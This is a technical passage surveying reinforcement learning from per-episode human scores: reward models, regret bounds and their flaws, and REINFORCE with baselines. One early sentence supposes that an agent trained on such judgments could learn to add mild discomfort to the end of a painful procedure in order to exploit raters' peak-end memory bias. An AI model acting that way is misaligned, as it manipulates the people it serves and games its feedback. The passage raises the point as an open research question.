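The clearest case is a simulated one-legged robot that Kim and colleagues trained to do a double backflip, using 300 human comparisons. The robot learned the move with the Preference Transformer but not with a single-step reward. A rater has to count rotations to tell a double backflip from a single one, and the robot's current posture doesn't show how many it has done.

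### A missing variable, or the rater's mind?

In the backflip and key examples, the score depends on a fact about the world that the state leaves out. Under the peak-end rule, it depends on the rater's memory. Early and colleagues note that the two cases are mathematically equivalent. In both, the score depends on a hidden variable that earlier steps have changed and that the agent can't read from the current state.

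The remedies differ, though. An engineer can add a rotation counter to the state, but if the hidden variable is a bias in the rater's memory, someone first has to decide whether the agent should cater to it. Kahneman and colleagues call the choice of the longer cold-water trial a mistake. An agent that learned from such judgments might learn to add a stretch of mild discomfort to the end of a painful procedure. Early and colleagues leave open whether an agent should cater to such a bias, but argue that the reward model should include it in either case.

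Some apparent history dependence may also come from the way people use a rating scale. A rater may grow stricter during a session, or give both a good episode and an excellent one the highest score available. In the second case, the scores are not additive even if the rater's underlying opinion is. Random noise matters less because it averages out over many ratings, but in a small dataset it can look like a pattern.

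### An experiment to separate the explanations

One could test these explanations by combining two beginnings, A and B, with two endings, x and y. Both beginnings must lead to the same state at the same step, so that either ending can follow either beginning. Raters would watch the four complete episodes and score each one. If the scores are additive, then

R(A, x) + R(B, y) = R(A, y) + R(B, x)

This is the test that the signal and the corridor failed, where the sums were 2 and 0.

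More ratings would reduce the noise. If scores for the same episode have a standard deviation of one level, and 100 different people rate each of the four episodes, the difference between the two sums has a standard error of 0.2 levels, so a real difference of one level would be five standard errors.

Showing raters the same episode early and late in a session would reveal drift in their scores, and a random order would keep drift from favouring any of the four combinations. The experimenter could also show some raters good episodes beforehand and others bad ones, to check for the effect that MacGlashan and colleagues found.

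An uneven scale can shrink or exaggerate differences between scores, but it can't reverse them. If people prefer x to y after A but y to x after B, no stretching of the scale will turn their scores into a sum over steps.

**A missing variable** could explain a difference between the sums, so the experiment needs a second round. In the coin task, suppose A picks up a coin and B doesn't. Adding the coin to the state might then remove the difference. The experimenter would next choose two beginnings that collect the same coins and end in the same cell, but only one of which passes right beside the danger cell. If the ranking of the endings still depends on the beginning, people are judging the path itself, and a fuller description of the current world won't be enough.

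## How is a reward learned from one score per episode, and how many episodes does it take?

Suppose a rater's average score for each trajectory τ is a fixed number R(τ), which may or may not be a sum over steps. To learn R, the agent has to predict the scores of new trajectories from the scores of those it has already seen. A table of scores wouldn't be enough, because even the coin task has up to about 10^60 trajectories and the agent would almost never see the same one twice.

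Chatterji et al. and Elahi et al. make it possible to learn a reward from one score per episode by assuming that the score depends on the trajectory τ only through the d numbers in the feature map φ(τ). They also assume that the agent knows from the start how to compute these numbers. In the coin task, d is 7, so the agent only has to learn how much each of the seven numbers affects the score.

### Good and bad labels

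In the model of Chatterji and colleagues, every feature has an unknown weight, and the weights form a vector w. The weighted sum of the features, w·φ(τ), determines the probability of a good label:

P(good | τ) = μ(w·φ(τ)), where μ is the logistic function

For example, if each coin has weight 1 and all other features have weight 0, the probability of a good label is 0.73 for an episode with one coin and 0.95 for an episode with three.

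To estimate the weights, the agent looks for those that make the labels it has received most probable. With y = 1 for good and y = 0 for bad, it minimises

−Σ [ y log μ(w·φ(τ)) + (1 − y) log(1 − μ(w·φ(τ))) ] + ½‖w‖²

where the sum runs over past episodes. The last term penalises large weights. Without it, the best fit after three good labels and no bad ones would have infinite weights. The function has a single minimum, which standard methods find quickly.

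An agent that always trusted its current estimate could get stuck. If its first attempt at fetching a coin happened to get a bad label, it might never try again. The usual remedy is **optimism**: the agent adds a bonus to each trajectory's estimated score that reflects how wrong the estimate could be, and then acts as if the inflated scores were true. The bonus here is

√κ · β · √(φ(τ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ(τ)), where Σ = κI + the sum of φφᵀ over past episodes

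The last square root measures how unfamiliar the features are. If the agent has seen n episodes with exactly the features φ(τ), scaled to length 1, and no others, it equals 1/√(κ + n). For a combination of features that the agent has never tried, it stays at 1/√κ. The factor β sets the level of confidence and grows slowly with the number of episodes. The factor κ is 1 divided by the slope of μ where μ is flattest, because labels reveal little about the weights there. If w can have length up to B, κ can be as large as e^B + e^(−B) + 2. (Chatterji and colleagues put the limit at e^B, which is slightly too low but makes no difference to the order of their results.)

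The agent doesn't know the transition probabilities either, so it estimates them by counting. The full algorithm adapts UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), a standard method for per-step rewards. In each episode, the agent

1. fits the weights to all labels so far;
2. estimates the transition probabilities from its counts;
3. inflates the estimated score of every trajectory with the bonus above, caps the result at 1, and adds a further bonus for each rarely tried state-action pair on the way;
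4. finds the policy, history-dependent if necessary, with the highest expected inflated score;
5. plays that policy once and receives a label.

With high probability, the inflated scores are never below the true ones. The inflated score of the policy chosen in step 4 is therefore at least the best policy's true score, so the agent falls short of the best policy by at most the amount of inflation. If the inflation was large, the agent has just played something unfamiliar, and the new data will shrink the bonus.

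**Regret** is the total loss over N episodes compared with playing the best policy every time. Chatterji and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors and terms that don't grow with N, it is at most

[ H√((H + S)·S·A) + H² + √(κd)·(d³ + B^(3/2)) ] · √N

with S states and A actions. Since the total grows as √N, the average loss per episode shrinks as 1/√N, and the agent needs four times as many episodes to halve it.

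Step 4 is hard to carry out in practice because it requires finding the best history-dependent policy for a score that isn't additive. Chatterji and colleagues have a second algorithm that avoids this difficulty in a narrower class of problems. Every feature must be a sum of per-step terms, the feature vectors of different steps must be orthogonal, and for every direction in feature space, some policy must move the average features at least a minimum distance that way. The algorithm replaces the bonus for the whole trajectory with the sum of per-step bonuses, which is never smaller. An approximate dynamic program can then find a nearly best policy in a reasonable time.

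To keep the larger bonus under control, the agent explores deliberately in episode t with probability 1/t^(1/3), or in about 500 of the first 6,000 episodes. Over N episodes, both the number of these exploratory episodes and the regret grow as N^(2/3), so halving the average loss takes eight times as many episodes instead of four times as many. The algorithm doesn't apply to the coin task, because whether the agent has picked up a coin is not a sum of per-step terms.

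### Scores with K levels

Elahi and colleagues give every level its own weight vector, w_0 to w_(K−1), and use the softmax function, which extends the logistic function to more than two outcomes:

P(score = i | τ) = exp(w_i·φ(τ)) / Σ_j exp(w_j·φ(τ))

If the weighted sums for three levels are 0, 1 and 2, the probabilities are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. With K = 2, the model is the logistic one with w = w_1 − w_0.

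The softmax treats the levels as unordered categories. Their order matters only in the target, which is the average level, R(τ) = Σ i · P(score = i | τ), so every step on the scale is worth the same. In the coin task with six levels, collecting two coins for certain scores 3. A gamble with a 60% chance of full success (score 5) and a 40% chance of ending in the danger cell (score 0) also averages 3, so an agent should be indifferent between the two, and a rater who would reject the gamble needs a different scale.

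The algorithm, K-UCBVI, again fits the weights by maximum likelihood, inflates the estimated scores, finds the best policy of any kind for the inflated scores and plays it. Elahi and colleagues assume the agent already knows the transition probabilities, so the algorithm doesn't need to count transitions or add a bonus for rarely tried actions. This assumption makes the problem considerably easier than the one Chatterji and colleagues solve.

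After n episodes, the inflated score is the estimate plus

(8K·e^(8B)/λ_n) · (log K + 2B) · √(log(4/δ)/(2n))

with a cap at K − 1. Here δ is the accepted probability of error, B limits the length of the weights, and λ_n is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix Σ_n built from the features of past episodes. It measures how well those episodes cover the direction they cover worst.

Because this bonus is the same for every trajectory, it can change which policy looks best only through the cap. With K = 4 and a bonus of 1, for example, all trajectories with estimated scores between 2 and 3 get an inflated score of 3, so the agent no longer distinguishes between them. The bonus of Chatterji and colleagues steers the agent towards trajectories it knows little about, but nothing does so here. The theory instead assumes that λ_n stays well above zero, which means the agent has somehow explored enough.

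*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that learn additive rewards from episode totals. It shows that fitting a reward first and then planning optimistically with it can fail completely, because the agent can get trapped in a region where it never collects evidence that the fitted reward is wrong.

### Does the proof for K levels work?

Elahi and colleagues state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most

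(32K·e^(8B)/λ) · (log K + 2B) · √((N/2)·log(12N/δ)) + 4K·√(N·log(18N·log N/δ))

where λ is the smallest of the λ_n. The bound is of order √N, like the one for good and bad labels, but it divides by λ, and λ is always zero.

Adding the same nonzero vector u to the weights of every level multiplies every exponential in the softmax by exp(u·φ(τ)). This factor cancels, so the probabilities don't change and the two sets of weights fit any data equally well. The matrix Σ_n is an average of terms (φ_j − φ_l)(φ_j − φ_l)ᵀ, where φ_j is a vector with K blocks that has φ(τ) in block j and zeros elsewhere. The vector v = (u, u, …, u) has the same product u·φ(τ) with every φ_j, so its product with every difference φ_j − φ_l is zero. Hence vᵀΣ_n v = 0 for any data, and Σ_n has no inverse.

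The matrix is never invertible, although Elahi and colleagues assume that it is. They suggest a regularised fit for cases where it isn't, but their theorem doesn't cover that fit.

The simplest repair is to set level 0's weights to zero and learn the other levels' weights relative to it. This loses no generality, because only differences between levels affect the scores, and the remaining weights still satisfy the same length limit B. The smallest eigenvalue is then 2/K² times that of the average of φφᵀ, so it is positive once past episodes have covered all d directions.

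The proof has other gaps that this doesn't close:

- λ is a minimum over all episodes, including the first. One episode covers only one direction, so λ is still zero if there are two or more features. The agent needs an exploration phase at the start, or a penalty like the one Chatterji and colleagues use.
- The proof bounds the error in the weights with an inequality that should contain the square of the error but has only the error itself. With the square restored, the error falls as n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/2), and the regret grows as N^(3/4).
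- It applies Hoeffding's inequality, which is for weights chosen in advance, to weights fitted to the same data.

Standard arguments for maximum likelihood start from the slope of the loss at the true weights and give an error of order n^(−1/2). A repaired algorithm could therefore probably achieve regret of order √N if it also explored enough, though the published proof doesn't establish this.

### How large are the bounds?

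Even if the formula is correct, it gives no useful guarantee for an experiment of realistic size. With four levels, B = 1, λ = 1 and 95% confidence, the regret bound is about 2.7 × 10^8 after 6,000 episodes, the number that Elahi and colleagues used in their grid experiments. But the agent can't lose more than 3 points per episode, so its regret over those episodes can't exceed 18,000. The bound falls below an average of 3 points per episode only after about 3 trillion episodes.

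These values of λ and B also understate the bound. With seven features and the repair above, λ can't exceed 1/56, which raises the bound to at least 1.5 × 10^10. B = 1 describes a rater who scores almost at random, because each level's weighted sum lies between −0.25 and 0.25, and every trajectory has an average score between 1.25 and 1.75. For a rater who gives the best trajectory the top score 90% of the time, B has to be at least 6.6, which raises the factor e^(8B) from about 3,000 to about 10^23.

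Chatterji and colleagues' bound depends less strongly on the rater's reliability. It grows with √κ, which is about 3 for a rater who labels the best trajectory good 90% of the time and about 10 for one who does so 99% of the time. But the other constants are just as discouraging. With seven features, B = 1 and 6,000 episodes, β is about 1.1 million. An agent that had seen the same features in every episode would still add a bonus of about 31,000 to a score that can't exceed 1.

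The bonus for rarely tried actions is also too large to be useful. On a grid with 64 cells, the bonus for an action in a given cell would stay at its maximum of 2 until the agent had tried that action there about 6,700 times. In 6,000 episodes of 50 steps, the agent tries each action in each cell only about 1,200 times on average.

Proofs of this kind often have loose constants because they have to cover the worst case. The results show how the regret grows with N but give almost no indication of how many episodes a particular task will take. Elahi and colleagues acknowledge that their constants are too large for practice, and in the experiments they replaced the bonus with 10/√n, which no theorem covers. This bonus is 1 point after 100 episodes and 0.13 points after 6,000.

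### The cost of seeing only a total

Several groups have measured how much harder it is to learn from one score per episode than from a score for every step. The comparison requires a reward that can be divided into steps, so they used additive rewards.

Efroni and colleagues count how often the agent visits each state-action pair in an episode, then use least squares to find the per-step rewards that, multiplied by these counts and summed, best fit the episode scores. If the agent knows the transition probabilities and plans optimistically, its regret is of order SAH√N, but finding the optimistic policy is computationally hard. A faster version adds random noise to the estimated rewards, with more noise where data are scarce, and then runs ordinary dynamic programming. Its regret is of order (SA)^(3/2)·H√N when the transitions are known, or S²A^(3/2)H^(3/2)√N if the agent also has to learn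 them.

When the agent receives a reward after every step, the best achievable regret is of order H√(SAN), even if it has to learn the transitions. For the grid, with 256 state-action pairs, the optimistic version is worse by a factor of √256 = 16. Efroni and colleagues leave open how much of this gap is unavoidable.

Du and colleagues divided each episode into m equal segments and gave the agent the total reward for each segment. Their regret bounds hardly depend on m. More segments give the agent more observations, but each observation covers fewer steps, and the two effects cancel out in estimates of a whole episode's value. In a small simulation with 3 states, 5 actions and 100 steps, the regret after 1,000 episodes was only slightly lower with many segments than with few.

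An agent may also have to learn from a fixed set of recorded episodes that some other policy produced. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that when rewards are additive, the recordings are sufficient if they contain each of the best policy's state-action pairs often enough, even if they never contain its whole sequence. This matters because a whole sequence can be very unlikely to appear in the recordings. If an agent chose among four actions at random for 50 steps, the probability that it played one particular sequence is 4^(−50), or about 10^(−30).

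The number of episodes needed depends on the **coverage coefficient** C, the largest ratio of how often the best policy uses a state-action pair at a given step to how often the recorded policy does. In the example, C is only 4 if the 50 steps pass through the same states whatever the agent does. Jia and colleagues fit per-step rewards to the totals in half of the recordings, use them to label the steps in the other half, and then run any algorithm that needs a reward at every step on the labeled half. For totals scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the error from the missing labels is of order H^(3/2)·√(C/n) with n recordings, provided C bounds this ratio for every policy the algorithm might return. They conclude that learning from totals is harder than learning from step rewards by only a polynomial factor in H.

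Ren and Xie show that an agent needs on the order of H⁴/ε² recorded episodes with totals to get within ε of the best expected total, where H is the number of steps per episode and each step is worth between 0 and 1. They prove that their algorithm achieves this when coverage is good and that no algorithm can do better in general. With a reward for every step, the known lower limit is on the order of H³/ε². For 50 steps and ε = 5, ignoring constants, these formulas give 250,000 episodes with only totals and 5,000 with a reward for every step.

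Their hardest case has only one state per step, two actions and no randomness in the transitions, so the difficulty comes entirely from combining H rewards into one number. If people compare two whole episodes instead, the number of episodes needed depends on H in the same way, up to constants that depend on how reliably people can tell the better episode from the worse one.

Different assumptions about noise explain much of the apparent conflict between the factor of H and the finding that extra segments hardly help. In the model of Du and colleagues, each step adds its own independent noise, so the noise in a total grows only as √H. Ren and Xie require only that a label lies between 0 and H and is right on average. That allows a rater who always answers either 0 or H, whose noise can be of order H. Human scores may well be closer to Ren and Xie's description, since a rater who can choose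 only "good" or "bad" cannot report a total precisely.

### When the cost is exponential

Learning from good-or-bad labels can take far more episodes than learning from totals. Du and colleagues also let raters label each segment good or bad, where the probability of a good label is a logistic function of the segment's total reward. The agent still aims to maximise the hidden total. If each step's reward is between -r and r, the regret of their algorithm contains the factor exp(Hr/(2m)), and they prove that every algorithm's regret has nearly the same exponential factor.

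This is because the logistic function is almost flat for large totals. An episode with a total of 10 gets a bad label about 45 times in a million, and one with a total of 11 about 17 times in a million, so an agent would need a very large number of labels to notice the difference. With totals of 0 and 1, the labels are good 50% and 73% of the time, so a few hundred episodes are plenty to tell them apart.

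Dividing an episode into segments makes the totals smaller and moves them to the steep part of the curve. The table shows the factor for H = 100 and r = 0.5, the values Du and colleagues used in their simulation.

| Segments per episode | Factor in the regret bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 × 10^10 |
| 2 | 270,000 |
| 5 | 150 |
| 10 | 12 |
| 20 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 1.3 |

In the simulation, which had 9 states, 5 actions and 30,000 episodes, regret rose steeply as the number of segments fell from 20 to 1. So when the learner sees only good-or-bad labels and not the totals, a few labels per episode lead to much lower regret than one.

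The bound of Chatterji and colleagues contains the same exponential. Their regret is polynomial in H but also includes √κ, which is about exp(Hr/2) if w·φ(τ) is a total that can reach Hr. This is the factor for a single segment. The proof that the factor is unavoidable doesn't carry over, because Chatterji and colleagues count good labels instead of hidden reward. The episodes with totals of 10 and 11 are almost equally likely to get a good label, so failing to tell them apart adds almost no regret.

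Chen and colleagues found that learning from only the total reward can take exponentially more episodes than learning from a reward after each step, even when episodes have just two steps. In their example, the transitions are known, the reward is additive, and each step's reward depends on d unknown numbers. With a reward after each step, an agent can get within ε of the best policy in about d²/ε² episodes. If it sees only the total, the number it needs to get within 0.1 grows exponentially with d. The total is as hard to learn as a reward that is flat almost everywhere and rises only when the action points close to a hidden direction in d-dimensional space. The share of directions close enough shrinks exponentially as d grows, so nearly every attempt is uninformative.

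Such a problem must have an enormous number of possible actions, since the bounds of Efroni and colleagues are polynomial in the number of state-action pairs. Chen and colleagues also prove that learning is feasible when one fixed distribution over state-action pairs covers everything the policies under consideration might do, with a coefficient C. About C·d·H³/ε² episodes are then enough, where d is the number of parameters that describe the reward and value functions. On the grid, C is at most 256, because a uniform distribution over the 256 pairs achieves that value.

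The most severe result is for a reward that isn't additive. An example is a lock with H switches, which the agent sets one at a time to left or right. The lock opens only if every switch is correct, so the score is the product of H values, each 1 for a correct switch and 0 for a wrong one. If every switch gets its own label, the agent can work out the whole combination from one attempt, because a wrong switch must belong in the other position. With only one label for the whole attempt, each failure rules out just one of the 2^H combinations, and 50 switches have about 10^15 of them.

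Ren and Xie prove that this is unavoidable when learning from recorded episodes. For scores that require every step to succeed, there are problems in which any method needs on the order of 2^H episodes to bring its expected loss below 1/8, even with deterministic transitions and a coverage coefficient of at most 2. Good coverage of individual steps was enough for additive rewards because every total provides some information about each of its steps, whereas an attempt at the lock provides information about a switch only if all the other switches are right.

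Ren and Xie measure this with a coefficient that compares how much two sets of step rewards differ with how much the resulting scores differ. The coefficient is 2^(H−1) for random attempts at two locks that differ in one switch. They show that a polynomial number of episodes is enough if this coefficient and a similar one for the Bellman equation are moderate, the agent knows the rule that combines the steps, and the rule allows a backward recursion.

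The lock also shows that the difficulty of learning depends heavily on the feature map. If the features record how the agent set each switch, plus a constant, a logistic model can describe the lock, but only with weights so large that κ grows exponentially with H. If one feature instead records whether the lock opened, the agent would quickly learn what that feature is worth, but whoever wrote the program to compute it would already have to know the combination. Similarly, in the coin task, the designer of φ(τ) has already worked out much of what the rater cares about.

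### Would a smaller class of policies need fewer episodes?

Learning can still take exponentially many episodes when the agent searches only among Markovian policies. The best policy for the lock is Markovian, since it sets each switch to a fixed position regardless of the past. It is also stationary if every switch has its own state. An agent that considered only such policies would still have 2^H candidates and a label that gives almost no information about which one is right. Ren and Xie define policies as Markovian throughout, as do Chen and colleagues, so their exponential lower bounds apply to agents that only need to match the best Markovian policy.

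Restricting the agent to Markovian policies doesn't make the transitions easier to learn either. Chatterji and colleagues' bound has extra factors of H and S because their estimates have to hold after every possible history. The estimates would have to do so even for a Markovian policy, because the score the agent can expect from a given next state depends on the history whenever the reward does.

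In the setting of Elahi and colleagues, the choice of policy class has even less effect on the number of scores needed. The agent knows the transition probabilities, so once it has fitted a reward, it can search for a policy in simulation without asking the rater for more scores. A smaller policy class makes this search take less computation. The number of scores needed depends on the number of features, the noise in the scores and how well past episodes cover the features.

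Policy-gradient methods skip the reward model and improve a Markovian policy directly from the scores. Efroni and colleagues warn that these methods can need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with H when exploration is difficult.

If the agent had only a few policies to choose from, it could compare them without a reward model. With ten policies and scores from 0 to 3, it could play each one 900 times and estimate its expected score with a standard error of at most 0.05. But the grid has too many stationary policies to do this, since even those that never randomise number up to 4^64, or about 10^38.

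The restriction also means that the two √N regret bounds no longer apply, because both compare the agent with the best history-dependent policy and assume that the agent can choose such policies itself. An agent that can't will lose at least the policy-class gap in every episode, however well it has learned the reward. In the example with the signal and the corridor, the gap is ½, so the agent loses 3,000 points over 6,000 episodes, and its regret grows in proportion to N.

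## How is a policy found once the search is limited to Markovian policies?

Every episode of K-UCBVI begins with a search for the best policy of any kind. Nobody has an efficient general method for that search, so Elahi and colleagues consider only stationary Markovian policies in their experiments. They improve one such policy by **policy gradient**, which estimates how the expected score would change if each parameter changed slightly, moves all the parameters a little in the direction that raises the score, and repeats.

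### The slope of the expected score

Let θ be the list of the policy's parameters and π_θ the policy they produce. With ρ for the starting probabilities, the probability of a trajectory is

P_θ(τ) = ρ(s_0) · π_θ(a_0 | s_0) · P(s_1 | s_0, a_0) · π_θ(a_1 | s_1) · … · P(s_H | s_(H−1), a_(H−1))

The expected score is J(θ) = Σ P_θ(τ) · R(τ), summed over all trajectories. A change in θ makes some trajectories more common and others rarer, but it doesn't change what any trajectory is worth. The gradient ∇J, which lists the slope of J for each parameter, is therefore

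∇J = Σ R(τ) · ∇P_θ(τ)

No computer can add up 10^60 terms, but a standard identity turns the sum into an average, which the agent can estimate from samples. The derivative of log P is ∇P/P, so ∇P = P · ∇log P, and

∇J = average over trajectories of [ R(τ) · ∇log P_θ(τ) ]

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. The starting and transition probabilities don't contain θ, so their derivatives are zero and they drop out. Only the policy's own terms remain:

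∇J = average over trajectories of [ R(τ) · Σ_t ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ]

To estimate the gradient, the agent plays some episodes, multiplies each score by that episode's summed log-derivatives, and averages the results. Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

This derivation doesn't use a Bellman equation. It uses one score per trajectory, without dividing that score among the steps or assigning values to states. The formula works equally well whether the score is a sum, a threshold, a maximum, or a label from a person who cannot explain it. Prajapat and colleagues point out that it also requires no knowledge of the environment if the agent can sample trajectories.

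The policy doesn't have to be Markovian either, because every line of the derivation still holds if π_θ(a_t | s_t) becomes π_θ(a_t | history). Prajapat and colleagues use the same algorithm for policies that see the past. REINFORCE would therefore work without the restriction to Markovian policies, although Elahi and colleagues write that the restriction allows them to use such methods. With the restriction, the policy for the grid is a small table of 256 parameters. Elahi and colleagues reject policies with a memory because these often become computationally intractable when episodes are long.

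### One update by hand

The policy in their experiments is a **softmax table**, with one parameter θ(a, s) for each action in each cell:

π_θ(a | s) = exp θ(a, s) / Σ_b exp θ(b, s)

Such a table can represent any stationary policy that gives every action some chance, and it can come as close as one likes to a policy that never randomises. Its log-derivatives are simple. When the agent takes an action in state s, the derivative is 1 − π(a | s) for the action it took and −π(a | s) for each of the others. Parameters for other states have derivative zero. (The formula that Elahi and colleagues print has π(a_t | s_t) in place of π(a | s), which is wrong for the actions the agent didn't take unless all actions are equally likely.)

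The two-door example shows how an update works. The agent scores 1 if the colour it picks in the corridor matches the door it came through. Suppose the current policy takes the red door with probability 0.8 and picks red with probability 0.5, so its expected score is 0.5. The agent samples three episodes.

| Episode | Score | Derivative for the red door | Derivative for the red pick |
|---|---|---|---|
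| Red door, red pick | 1 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Red door, blue pick | 0 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| Blue door, red pick | 0 | −0.8 | +0.5 |

Multiplying each derivative by the episode's score and averaging gives an estimated slope of 0.07 for the red door and 0.17 for the red pick. The exact slopes are 0 and 0.15. With a step size of 3, the red parameters rise by 0.2 and 0.5, and the blue ones fall by the same amounts. The new policy takes the red door with probability 0.86 and picks red with probability 0.73, which raises the expected score to 0.66.

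The gradient method handles the corridor, where a backward pass couldn't start, because each sampled episode contains both the door and the pick. But if a random light replaces the agent's choice of door, every Markovian policy scores ½, so the gradient is zero for all of them. The method can't improve on that score because it only searches Markovian policies.

### A loop with one new score per round

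Elahi and colleagues combine this search with the reward model. They start with some policy parameters θ and reward weights ŵ, and then repeat the following steps:

1. Compute an optimistic score for any trajectory by taking the score that ŵ predicts, adding the bonus 10/√n, and capping the result at K − 1.
2. Simulate 50 trajectories with the current policy and the known transition probabilities, and estimate the gradient of the average optimistic score.
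3. Move θ a small step along the gradient, and return to step 2 until θ has almost stopped changing.
4. Play the resulting policy for one episode and get one score from the rater.
5. Adjust ŵ to the scores received so far, keeping the weights within their length limit.

(In the supplement's pseudocode, the inner loop ends only after the new score, which would mean one score per gradient step. The text of the paper places the score after convergence.)

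Steps 2 and 3 happen in simulation, so the rater sees only the episode in step 4. Even with one gradient step per round, 6,000 rounds require 300,000 simulated trajectories, or 15 million simulated moves. Each search starts from the previous round's policy and can stop wherever the slope is small, even if a better policy exists.

Early in this loop, the bonus makes the true gradient zero, so only sampling noise moves the policy. With K = 4, the bonus is at least 3 for the first 11 episodes, so every trajectory reaches the cap and gets the same optimistic score. With K = 6, the same happens for the first four episodes. Later, when few scores reach the cap, the bonus hardly changes the true gradient but makes the gradient estimate noisier.

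### Why the estimates are noisy

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that REINFORCE reinforces every action in a trajectory in proportion to the same episode return. If an agent collects three coins and then walks into the danger cell, its steps towards the coins and its step into danger all get zero credit. The method still works on average, because good actions occur more often in episodes with high scores. But it may take many episodes to separate the effect of one action from those of the other 49.

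Suppose the agent passes through a cell once per episode and chooses among four actions with equal probability, one of which leads to an expected score 0.1 higher than the others. The slope of the expected score with respect to that action's parameter is 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.1, or about 0.019. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, the estimate from one trajectory has a standard error of about 0.43, even after subtracting the average score. With 50 trajectories the error is still about 0.06, three times the slope. Reducing the error to the size of the slope would take roughly 530 trajectories.

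When an agent receives a reward after every step, it can remove part of this noise. An action can't affect rewards that came before it, so those rewards add only noise to its credit. *Reusing Trajectories in Policy Gradients Enables Fast Convergence* (2025) compares REINFORCE with GPOMDP, an estimator that credits each reward only to the actions up to that step. If each of the 50 rewards adds the same amount of independent noise, GPOMDP halves the noise variance on average.

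An episode score is a single number, so the part earned before an action can't be left out when crediting that action. If rewards arrive step by step, they can be separated this way even in a non-Markovian problem. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, trains policies with a memory and leaves out the rewards from before each action. When the only signal comes at the end, the first actions are the hardest to credit. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) calls this weak and noisy signal for early decisions a long-standing obstacle.

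### Subtracting a baseline

A common remedy is to subtract a number b, called a **baseline**, from the score before multiplying it by the log-derivatives. This leaves the average gradient unchanged. In any state, the action probabilities add up to 1, so their derivatives add up to 0:

Σ_a π(a | s) · ∇log π(a | s) = Σ_a ∇π(a | s) = 0

The log-derivative of an action therefore averages to zero, and it still does when multiplied by a number that is already fixed when the agent acts.

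In the example with the doors, suppose the rater gives 3 for a match and 2 for a mismatch, instead of 1 and 0. The best policy and the exact slopes stay the same, but the same three episodes now give quite different estimates.

| Scores for the three episodes | Estimated slope, red door | Estimated slope, red pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 3, 2, 2 | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| Exact slope | 0 | 0.15 |

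With the higher scores, the update makes the red door less likely, although the only successful episode went through it. This happens because the failed episode through the blue door also has a positive score, and the derivative for a rare action is large. Subtracting 2 from every score restores the first row.

With scores of 2 and 3, the estimate from a single episode for the red pick has a variance of 1.60. Subtracting a baseline of 2.5, the average score, reduces the variance to 0.04, so the agent needs a fortieth as many episodes for the same precision. Elahi and colleagues include no baseline in their gradient formula or pseudocode, although their scores run from 0 to K − 1 and the bonus raises them further.

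Even with a baseline, the noise can become a bigger problem as the policy improves. *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator* (2026) divides the variance of the estimate by the square of the true gradient and shows that this ratio can rise sharply near the best policy. For the red pick, with the average score subtracted, the ratio rises from 1.8 at the starting policy to about 100 once the agent chooses red 99% of the time at both steps. By then nearly every episode succeeds, and the agent learns mainly from its rare mistakes.

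### Crediting what each step adds

A baseline may depend on everything that happened before the action, even if the policy depends only on the current cell. The agent can therefore use the history to reduce noise during training and still learn a Markovian policy.

Prajapat and colleagues use this freedom for tasks in which a program can score an unfinished trajectory. They define the **marginal gain** of a step as the change in the trajectory's score when the new state is added. The gains over an episode add up to the final score minus the score of the starting state. When the agent chooses an action, the earlier gains are already fixed, so the estimator can drop them, as it would past rewards, and credit the action with only the sum of the gains that follow. They prove that this leaves the average gradient unchanged for any reward that depends on the set of visited states, where each state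 includes its step number.

The later gains add up to the final score minus the score of the episode so far, so the method is REINFORCE with the score so far as the baseline. Suppose an agent in the coin task with six levels picks up coins at steps 10, 20 and 35 and enters the danger cell at step 40.

| Steps | Score before the action | Credit in plain REINFORCE | Credit from marginal gains |
|---|---|---|---|
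| 1–10 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 11–20 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 21–35 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| 36–40 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| 41–50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Plain REINFORCE learns nothing from this episode because it multiplies every gradient term by zero. With marginal gains, the actions just before the danger cell get the most blame. The actions after it rightly get none, since the agent could no longer change the outcome. The early actions still get some undeserved blame, which only other episodes can correct.

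A fitted reward model can supply these partial scores even when a person gives only one score at the end. In the coin task, a program can compute all seven features at any step by treating the current cell as the final one. The model's predictions for unfinished episodes may be poor, since it was fitted only to scores for complete ones. That would make the baseline less effective, but it wouldn't bias the gradient, because the baseline can be any number fixed before the action. Elahi and colleagues could therefore have used marginal gains without asking the rater for more scores.

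Many reinforcement learning methods go further and replace the rest of the episode with a learned value of the next state. This is risky here because a learned value that depends only on the state averages over different pasts, which brings back the problem with the corridor.

Prajapat and colleagues show that training on marginal gains can work in long episodes. In one experiment, the score was how much of a track a simulated racing car covered with its camera in an episode of up to 700 steps. A policy trained on marginal gains, with a learned baseline, drove the whole lap of 13 turns after about 6,000 updates of 8 trajectories each. A penalty for approaching the walls and a precomputed reference path gave the car some help. A policy trained on an additive reward, which rewarded the car again for areas it had already seen, hardly moved from the start.

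This comparison shows that the additive reward was the wrong objective, but not how much noise the marginal gains removed. Measuring that would require training on the same score with plain REINFORCE. Prajapat and colleagues used 500 trajectories per update for their 40-step grid tasks, ten times as many as Elahi and colleagues used for 50 steps.

### The coin experiment

Elahi and colleagues tested their loop on the coin task. They built the simulated rater by writing rules for the scores and fitting softmax weights to those rules, so the rater followed exactly the kind of model the agent was trying to learn. They ran 6,000 episodes 20 times, with K = 4 and with K = 6, and plotted the average true score with a band of two standard deviations on either side.

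They report that the agent learned an optimal policy, but they don't explain how they determined that it was optimal. The search covered only stationary policies, so it could at most have found the best stationary policy.

They also tested how unreliable scores affected the agent by replacing some scores with a level drawn uniformly at random. A noise level of 0.1 meant that 10% of the scores were random. The agent learned more slowly as the noise increased.

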